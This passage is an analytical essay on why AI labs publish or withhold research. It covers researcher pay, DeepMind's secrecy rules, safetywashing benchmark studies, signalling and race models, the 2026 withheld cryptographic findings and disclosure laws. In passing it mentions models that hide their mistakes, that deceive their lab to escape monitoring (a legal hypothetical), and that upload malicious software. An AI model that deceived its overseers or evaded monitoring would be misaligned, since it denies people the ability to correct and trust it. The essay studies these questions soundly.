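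Some contracts also forbid employees to criticise the company. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that many DeepMind staff had signed such a non-disparagement clause as a condition of employment. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that one said it was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. Google says it does not apply the clause to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but staff also want the old contracts changed. The clause matters more for safety research than for capabilities research, because describing a harm that a company's model can cause may well count as criticising the company.

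### Pay, shares and computing power in place of papers

In the bargaining model of Gans and colleagues, a lab can always get a researcher to agree to secrecy by paying her as much as she thinks publishing is worth. Whether high salaries make this easy depends on how that value changes as she gets richer.

Suppose a researcher earns $200,000 and would give up $30,000 of it to publish. If her pay rises to $5 million and publishing is still worth $30,000 to her, the lab can compensate her for not publishing with less than 1% of her salary. She might value publishing no more than before if she wanted papers mainly to get a well-paid job and now has one. But Stern measured the discount as a percentage of pay. If she would still give up 15%, the lab would have to pay her $750,000. She might give up that much if she already has all the money she wants, because another million dollars would change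 her life less than recognition or a chance to reduce harm.

Shares also discourage researchers from leaving, because employees usually receive them in instalments over several years and lose the remainder if they leave. A researcher whose lab refuses to release her paper must weigh publishing it against keeping shares that could be worth far more than her salary. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former DeepMind employees described why colleagues had left. Their reasons included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Neither of these reasons involves a promise of more freedom to publish.

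Computing power may be the hardest benefit to replace. A researcher who studies the largest models can't continue that work at a university without them, so she may accept secrecy in order to do the experiments at all. A lab can also use computing power to steer people towards work that it won't publish. At DeepMind, teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams did, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

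Pay can compensate researchers for having fewer publications to show future employers, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who wants other labs to adopt her test before they release their next models. If labs do offer money in place of the right to publish, the offer should work least well on the researchers who care most about safety.

### The publication rule with outside offers

The earlier rule needs one more term. A lab publishes a result when

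pay saved + value of recruits attracted > profit lost to rivals + extra pay to match outside offers

The last term counts only the cost of matching offers that the authors receive because of the paper. It can't be larger than the cost of losing and replacing them, since above that amount the lab would let them leave.

In the earlier example, publishing a method that halves how often models mislead their users saved the lab $1 million in pay, attracted recruits worth $2 million and cost $0.5 million in profit. Suppose publishing would also lead a rival to offer one of the paper's authors $1.5 million more than she earns, and the lab would match the offer. The lab still publishes, because the benefit of $3 million exceeds the total cost of $2 million. If the rival would make the same offer to a second author, the cost rises to $3.5 million and the lab withholds the paper, even though sharing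 the method would still cost it only $0.5 million in profit.

The new term also changes what happens when competition for researchers becomes stronger. Suppose that it multiplies the pay saved, the value of recruits and the cost of matching offers by the same number, k. If only one author gets an offer, the lab publishes when

k × (3 − 1.5) > 0.5

which holds for any k above one third, so stronger competition favours publication. With two offers, the bracket becomes 3 − 3, and no amount of competition will get the paper released. If a third author got an offer, stronger competition would make publishing steadily more expensive.

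Publishing the finding that the lab's best-selling model hides its mistakes brings $2.5 million in benefits and costs $12 million in lost sales. Without outside offers, competition a little under five times as strong is enough for the lab to publish. If the paper also provokes one outside offer of $1.5 million, competition has to be more than twelve times as strong.

The real figures may not look like this. Rivals may bid less for safety researchers than for people who can make models more capable, in which case safety papers would cost labs less to release. But many safety researchers know how to train and test large models, and rivals can hire them for those skills. Labs may also not need to match every offer. Fortune reported in an August 2025 headline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his staff were refusing $100 million from Meta and that he was not matching salaries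 to keep them. If he was right, the last term was close to zero for those people, at least then.

### Google DeepMind's 2025 publication rules

DeepMind once looked like the best example of a company that recruited through openness. Sifted cites an estimate that DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. In 2023, after ChatGPT took it by surprise, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

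*DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, published by the Financial Times on 1 April 2025, drew on accounts from seven current and former research scientists, who described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look bad compared with other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," as quoted by Márquez in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

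Two of the alleged refusals concerned safety. A current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped research showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT for fear that it would look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to the company disputed this, saying that DeepMind did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw. Both sources were anonymous and the ChatGPT paper is not public, so outsiders cannot determine who was right.

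The new rules worried staff who had built their careers on publications. One former researcher called being unable to publish a "career killer", and people with knowledge of the matter said the reviews had contributed to some departures. DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing AI research and was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish. The person close to the company added that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the changes would spare researchers months of work the company would never approve.

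The case strongly supports the claim that commercial competition can make a lab publish less, but it gives much less support to the hidden-talent argument. The sources spoke of rivals copying methods and of Gemini's reputation, and none said that DeepMind held papers back to hide its researchers. The six-month embargo also fits a commercial motive better, because a method can lose much of its commercial value in that time, while an author whose paper appears six months late is still an attractive recruit.

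Nolan's August 2026 account repeats the 2025 rules and does not mention any relaxation of them. That month Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed day-to-day control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer.

### Whether secrecy keeps researchers or drives them away

The main objection to this view is that secrecy may drive away the researchers it is meant to keep. Shvadron found that companies whose papers attracted more attention later kept more of their researchers. Zeki Data, the source of the figures in Nolan's article, suggests that DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions, since the lab's hiring position worsened over the same period.

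The timing alone doesn't prove that the rules were responsible for the departures. DeepMind was also turning from open-ended science towards products, and its rivals were offering a lot of money. A quarter of recent leavers, the largest group, went to Anthropic, which has said that it generally does not publish capabilities research. Anthropic would have been an odd choice for people who left mainly to publish such work, although safety researchers might have had reason to expect more freedom there.

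The objection is strongest for researchers who are already well known. In the earlier example, the lab made $2 million a year from a researcher while rivals underrated her and $0.3 million once they knew her worth. While she is unknown, secrecy earns the lab more unless it raises her chance of leaving by more than 85 percentage points. If rivals already know her worth, the lab earns $0.3 million whether or not she publishes, and refusing to let her publish only gives her a reason to leave. A self-interested lab would therefore let only its well-known researchers publish. But the unknown junior researchers most need papers to build a career, and the best of them may choose another employer from the start.

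The number of researchers who leave because of secrecy also depends on what other labs do. If every large lab restricts publication, a frustrated researcher gains nothing by moving to another one. She can still found a company or return to a university. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that unusually many of DeepMind's "more research-heavy people" were starting their own ventures and taking friends with them.

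## The view that safety papers serve as advertising

On the view that safety papers serve as advertising, labs publish them mainly to impress researchers choosing where to work, customers choosing which model to buy and regulators deciding how strict to be. These readers can't see how carefully each lab works, but they can read what it publishes. The papers cost little compared with training a model, and a lab that looks responsible finds it easier to hire idealistic people, sell to cautious companies and persuade officials not to regulate it strictly.

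Some safety campaigners add that the idealists a lab recruits this way may end up making its models more capable. They expect labs to favor research that produces attractive pictures of a model's inner workings over research that could delay a product. Brockman's 2018 remark about a safety "fig leaf" at other institutions suggests that people who run labs have had similar suspicions about each other.

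### Critics who disagree about the danger

Some of these critics think AI is very dangerous and that labs do too little about it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies often present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Several of its authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

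Others think that labs talk about distant catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors and marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, says in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers such as the military use of AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors how important their own work is.

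Industry figures who oppose regulation think the labs exaggerate the danger. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules in a company's favour, such as rules smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

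If Ren and colleagues are right, labs should favour reassuring results, such as a new model's higher score for truthfulness, whereas if Sacks is right, they should favour frightening ones. An alarming paper about a lab's own model is therefore evidence for Sacks's charge and against that of Ren and colleagues. If a critic treats both reassuring and alarming papers as advertising, no paper could contradict the critic's theory.

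### What a safety paper tells a recruit

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, and less able people find studying harder. A degree can then reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, because only able people find it worth the effort.

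Applicants to a lab have the same problem in reverse, since they want to know whether the lab is careful. Let B be what a lab gains when applicants, customers and officials believe that it is. An action is a useful signal of care when

cost to a careful lab < B < cost to a careless lab

If both costs are below B, both kinds of lab will take the action, so applicants will learn nothing from it about a lab's care. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is meant to indicate.

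The table applies this test to three actions. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and B is 10.

| Action | Cost to a careful lab | Cost to a careless lab | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished interpretability demonstration | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Three-month delay to a release | 8 | 14 | Careful lab only |
| Publishing a finding that harms its own product | 6 | 20 | Careful lab only |

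In May 2024, Anthropic demonstrated its interpretability research by letting people talk to a version of its Claude model in which researchers had strengthened an internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into almost every conversation. An applicant who wanted to work with skilled interpretability researchers could learn from this that Anthropic employed them, but not whether its managers would hold back a model if those researchers found something worrying. A careless lab with enough money could hire a similar team and put on a similar demonstration.

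In the delay example, both labs lose $14 million in sales. But the careful lab values the chance to prevent accidents through longer testing at $6 million, so its net cost is only $8 million. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discussed a real delay in an October 2023 report on costly signals, which it defined as statements or actions whose sender would lose something by backing down. It argued that Anthropic had shown restraint by holding back Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, sat on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so she had no obvious interest in praising Anthropic.

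Outsiders often can't tell why a lab has delayed a release. The model may not be ready, or the lab may lack the computing power to serve customers. When a lab announces that a model is too dangerous to release, it also tells everyone how powerful the model is. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, but it also got publicity that a weaker model would not have brought.

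An honest report of a product's faults hurts a careless lab more than a careful one, because the careless lab's product probably has more of them. A careful lab that has already fixed most faults will lose few customers. Publishing such a report is therefore a sign of care, but only if readers believe that the lab looked properly for faults and the findings really do put customers off. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, since people will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also handle their email. Companies might well want to buy a model that can break into well-defended computers, but they are less likely to want one that hides its mistakes from them. A recruit should therefore give a lab more credit for publishing an embarrassing finding than a merely frightening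 one. Some findings are both, such as Anthropic's account of one of its models uploading malicious software to a public code library.

Stronger competition for researchers makes some of these signals less informative. If competition raises B from 10 to 15, a careless lab will also delay its release, because it gains 15 and loses 14. Applicants then learn nothing from the delay, although they can still tell the two labs apart by the damaging finding. They can also ask friends at a lab, or people who have left it, how it treats safety. Customers and regulators have fewer such contacts, so a lab may fool them with a paper that would not fool a well-connected recruit.

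### Measuring safetywashing

Ren and colleagues made the main attempt to measure how easily a lab could present capability as safety. They asked whether the models that scored well on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, were simply the most capable ones.

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score. For the main analysis, they took 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. That combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one capability test usually did well on the others.

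The researchers then ranked the same models on each safety test, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. They compared each ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman's correlation. A correlation of 100% means the more capable of any two models always scored as safer, and −100% means it always scored as less safe. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

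| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
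| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply echo the user's views | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A lab could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, then announce that its models had become more truthful. This would be harder with benchmarks for sycophancy or weapons knowledge, on which more capable models tended to score worse.

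Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how the choice of measure can mislead. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and always says it is 60% confident, while another answers 90% correctly and always says 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better and which in this simple case equals

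(stated confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term is zero for both models. The second term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second model, so the second model seems much better calibrated, although it is only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure that uses only the calibration error.

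A high correlation does not mean that the safety property is unimportant or that a lab has deceived anyone. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, even if it improved only because it was larger. The correlation also doesn't discredit a paper that tests one model with and without a new safety method, since the model's general capability is roughly the same in both tests. A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

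The range of models probably also affected the figures. The smallest had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest were among the biggest that anyone could then download. Such large differences in capability tend to produce high correlations. Leading labs' newest models are much closer in capability, so differences in their safety scores may depend more on what each lab did about safety.

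The study also provides little evidence about motive. Ren and colleagues suggest that safetywashing comes partly from public relations, but also from researchers who frame capabilities work as safety to win grants, and from a habit of labelling anything from a famous safety team as safety research. They did not measure how common each cause was, or count how many of the labs' papers were safetywashing. They did criticise Google DeepMind for using part of a social bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. The questions in that part include enough information to answer correctly, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The test's designers had included those questions only for comparison with others where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

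### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found the same problem with BBQ. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. This fits the advertising view, but companies may simply use BBQ because it is familiar and easy to score.

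Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. A lab could therefore also make itself look good by running several tests of bias and publishing only the one on which its model did best. Ren and colleagues' correlations would not reveal this, because the chosen test might not correlate with capability.

The choice of score within a single test can matter as much. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each was unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 on the test's main score, beating five of the 21 models tested. That score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation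 of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, so correlations based on a few models need caution, perhaps including those based on 26.

Greater capability may worsen some safety results for agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and reported early signs from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. If this holds up, labs will find it harder to pass off a more capable agent as a safer one, and they will more often have to decide whether to publish unwelcome results.

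### Sincere warnings and useful papers

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the labs did not invent the danger to sell their products. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Alexander also points to people who gave up valuable shares to leave a lab and warn about AI.

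This is good evidence against the simplest form of Sacks's charge, that the warnings are only a commercial tactic. It is weaker evidence about publishing, because a lab whose leaders sincerely fear AI can still choose to publish the papers that make it look best. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point to Canadian parliamentarians. He said the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", but that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to openparliament.ca.

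A paper written for publicity can also be correct and useful. Even if a lab publishes a deception test to impress recruits, other labs can use it and outside researchers can find its mistakes. Merton made much the same point about scientists, whose private motives matter less when expert colleagues check their work, though outside researchers can check only what a lab publishes.

### The "race to the top"

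Anthropic argues that competition over reputation can make the whole industry safer, and calls this a "race to the top". Amodei has said that if a company shows it can be both safe and competitive, others will have reasons to copy it, including regulation, customers' views and "the kinds of people who want to work at different places". In publishing, this would mean that one lab releases a thorough safety report, applicants ask its rivals why they haven't done the same, and the rivals follow.

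The signalling model suggests that once every lab publishes safety reports, a careful lab gains no advantage from publishing an ordinary one. It has to do something careless labs are still unwilling to do, such as testing the product it sells and reporting the faults. Standards rise if the other labs eventually do the same. But if applicants can't tell a thorough report from a polished one, labs will compete on polish and publish more safety papers without making them more informative.

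Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that competition brings some improvements, particularly when customers complain about an unreliable model and a rival could fix the problem first. But he objects that competition puts pressure on labs without ensuring that all of them act safely. Anthropic often cites its safety framework for handling dangerous capabilities as a success for the race to the top, but Meta didn't publish one until 17 months later. Adler therefore also wants regulation, since a lab that can hire and sell without a reputation for safety has little reason to join the race.

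## The view that danger, principle and law decide what is published

Adler wants regulation because he doubts that concern for reputation will restrain every lab. The remaining view is that danger, principle and law already decide most of what labs publish, and that impressing recruits matters little. Many other results stay unpublished because nobody has time to write them up.

This view could be right even if labs are selfish. A serious accident at one lab could bring strict regulation on all of them, so each may want its rivals to have good safety methods.

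### What the organisations have promised

OpenAI set out the principle in its 2018 Charter, when it was still a non-profit. It was then publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but it is unclear how far the company still follows it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five new principles without mentioning publishing research. Euronews (2026) noted that he also left out the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if it came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI (2026) said in June that the five principles guide its work. Altman promised to be open about when, how and why they change, but he did not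 say whether the Charter's 2018 sentence on publishing still applies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that studied how to align very powerful AI, went much further. Its *2018 Update*, by executive director Nate Soares (2018), announced that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could see what happened. MIRI had no product to protect, so commercial secrecy can't explain its policy.

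The policy now covers much less work. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned in 2023 to warning the public and policymakers, according to MIRI (2024). In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee confirmed that the institute had kept its research private by default for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. But the employee said that this was not why MIRI doesn't publish full lists of its outputs and budget, and that a critic had probably overestimated how much work it withheld out of fear. Danger therefore explains only part of what MIRI doesn't publish, even though the institute is famous for keeping dangerous ideas private.

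Anthropic gave a similar reason for secrecy in its 2023 statement on capabilities research, saying that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." Its practice still broadly fits that statement. It has published mathematical results that its models found, which reveal what the models can do but not how Anthropic trained them. Its leaders have described its policy on safety research differently. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that "we publish our safety research". Chris Olah, another co-founder, has said that Anthropic weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Olah's version allows Anthropic to withhold safety work, and some outsiders suspect that it withholds a good deal.

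### Why a lab might share safety work and withhold capabilities work

The strategic argument for treating the two kinds of research differently is easiest to see in a race between two labs. Suppose that labs A and B are both trying to build a very powerful AI system, and that they have constant chances of success of *a* and *b* per year. Lab A then finishes first with probability

a / (a + b)

and the average wait until one of them finishes is 1/(a + b) years. With invented rates of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, A has a 60% chance of finishing first and the average wait is two years.

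Suppose also that the finished system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that A has found a safety method that halves this to 10%. If A keeps the method to itself, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%. The table shows what happens depending on which results A shares with B.

| What A shares | A's chance of finishing first | Average wait | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
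| Nothing | 60% | 24 months | 14% |
| The safety method | 60% | 24 months | 10% |
| A training method that raises B's rate to 0.3 | 50% | 20 months | 15% |
| A single method that does both | 50% | 20 months | 10% |

Lab A reduces the risk of catastrophe by sharing the safety method, and gives up nothing in the race. If it shared the training method, it would lose its lead, leave everyone less time to prepare and slightly raise the risk. Without having to consider what its researchers want, a lab would therefore keep the training method private and have no reason to hide the safety method, whether it wanted only to win or only to avoid catastrophe.

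Sharing capabilities research doesn't always change who leads. Suppose lab A has a 60% chance of finishing ahead of lab B. If they shared their methods and both became 50% faster, the race would end sooner, but A's chance would still be 60%. But a leading lab's methods are usually more useful to its rivals than theirs are to it, so it expects openness to help them more.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) adds that openness is dangerous because it makes the race between labs closer. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a lab that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its AI after the rest of the system works. The lab can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only one month ahead, it would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system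 slower or less capable. Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open in any case, so he thought a general push for openness would mainly speed up other AI research.

Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a lab's own staff miss. He thought developers could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do.

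Bostrom also accepted that openness helps companies recruit, probably above all among the most capable young researchers. He called this a reason for openness "quite independent of any altruistic concern". He left this and other private benefits out of his overall assessment because he was asking which kinds of openness would be good for the world. His argument explains why a public-spirited lab would share safety work and withhold capabilities work, but it isn't evidence that labs decide this way. His remarks on labs' actual motives fit the recruitment view better.

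He also considered a lab that starts open and becomes closed later, as Sutskever had proposed in his 2016 email. Openness has smaller drawbacks in the early years, since most of the information would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. But if a lab can reverse its policy, outsiders can't rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager questioned whether labs become more reckless when they know how close the race is. In their model, labs trade safety for speed, and a parameter called decisiveness measures how reliably the more capable lab wins. If winning depends largely on luck, the extra speed isn't worth the risk of an accident. As decisiveness rises, the race is at first most dangerous when capabilities are secret, because a lab may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous only when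 decisiveness is high. The model concerns what labs know about each other's progress, so it gives them a reason to publish test scores but not training methods. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

### When a safety result also helps in the race

The argument does not settle whether a lab should publish a result that makes models both safer and more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. In the table, sharing such a method reduces the risk to 10%, but A loses its lead. A lab that cared only about winning would withhold the method, while one that cared only about safety would share it unless it expected the closer race to make both labs cut their testing. If that raised the risk from 10% to 15%, sharing would be worse than withholding.

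Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a safety result will have other uses. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large the error could be, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. Soares thought MIRI should share its insights as widely as possible if alignment research produced only insights like that. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought a good theory of alignment might turn out to be like probability theory, and that MIRI should therefore delay its releases, perhaps for a very long time.

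His second reason was that MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding some ideas because they would later have to decide whether those ideas were safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group.

This reasoning could justify withholding almost anything, because nearly any insight into how AI models work might someday help someone build a stronger one. MIRI had no sales to protect, but a company that withheld research to protect its profits could give the same explanation.

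### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In December 2026, the rival labs Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding results because of the danger. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

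The labs did reveal that the weaknesses exist, a partial disclosure that warns defenders without showing attackers how to exploit them. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and they urged everyone to move to those standards faster.

The labs may not have made the decision alone. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that they had been discussing the problem privately with the government since the summer. VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had. The National Security Agency (NSA) disputed reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). VandeHei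 also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, outsiders may sometimes attribute a decision to a lab's own caution when officials influenced it.

An earlier decision by Anthropic makes danger a more convincing explanation. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which the company published in July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them threatened nobody, whereas the attacks that Anthropic withheld in December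 might have threatened someone. The company was competing for much the same researchers in both months, and either set of findings would have impressed them.

Other motives explain the December decision less well. Knowing a weakness in internet encryption doesn't help a lab sell its models, so the labs had little reason to keep the findings as a trade secret. They did have a commercial reason to avoid blame for a wave of thefts. Customers also learned from the announcement how powerful the unreleased models were, but the labs could have got that publicity by publishing in full.

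Labs can also withhold work out of sincere concern and turn out to be wrong. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that fear "a misplaced worry".

Secrecy can also leave defenders less prepared. The organisations selected to receive Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 through Project Glasswing had signed non-disclosure agreements. Congressman Gottheimer asked Anthropic to cancel part of the agreement so that these companies could share their findings with trusted partners in their industries, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Concern about danger was therefore a reason both to restrict the information and to share it.

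### What the law requires labs to disclose

California and the European Union now oblige the largest AI developers to disclose some safety information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

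- publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model, which summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days

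The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

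The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it. Under the code, companies with the most capable models send the European AI Office their safety frameworks and detailed reports on each model's risks and safeguards, but they have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

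Neither law obliges a lab to publish a research paper. Suppose again that a team finds that its lab's best-selling model hides mistakes when it works unsupervised. If the mistakes are ordinary errors in spreadsheets or software, the finding probably falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the lab can keep it private. If the model deceives the lab to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the lab must report it to the Office of Emergency Services, but the public still might not hear about it. The lab can also choose whether to publish a safety method that works well, such as the one that halves how often models mislead users.

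SB 53's penalties may also be too small to decide a difficult case. A violation can cost up to $1 million, while publishing the embarrassing finding in the invented example would have cost the lab $12 million in sales. The EU can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is a much stronger deterrent. The law therefore probably explains why labs publish safety frameworks and some of what their system cards contain, but it explains little about which papers they release.

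### The time it takes to write up research

The simplest reason not to publish is that writing takes time. A researcher can tell her colleagues about a result in an afternoon, but to publish it she has to run further experiments, explain things her colleagues already know, prepare figures and answer reviewers. The paper then has to pass publication review, and the people who know enough to judge it tend to be busy.

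Suppose a team needs three months to obtain a result and one more to write it up and get it approved. It completes three results a year if it writes up everything and four if it writes up nothing. A team that believes it has only a few years to make AI safe may prefer the extra result, especially if the people who most need to know about its work are colleagues. Soares gave this as one of MIRI's reasons for making its research private. He believed that the institute would reach important insights sooner if it spent less time explaining its work, and that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders.

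This can explain why some safety research is never published even though it is harmless, would not embarrass the lab and is of no use to competitors. But it does not explain why a lab would block a paper its researchers had already written, as Google DeepMind staff alleged happened there.

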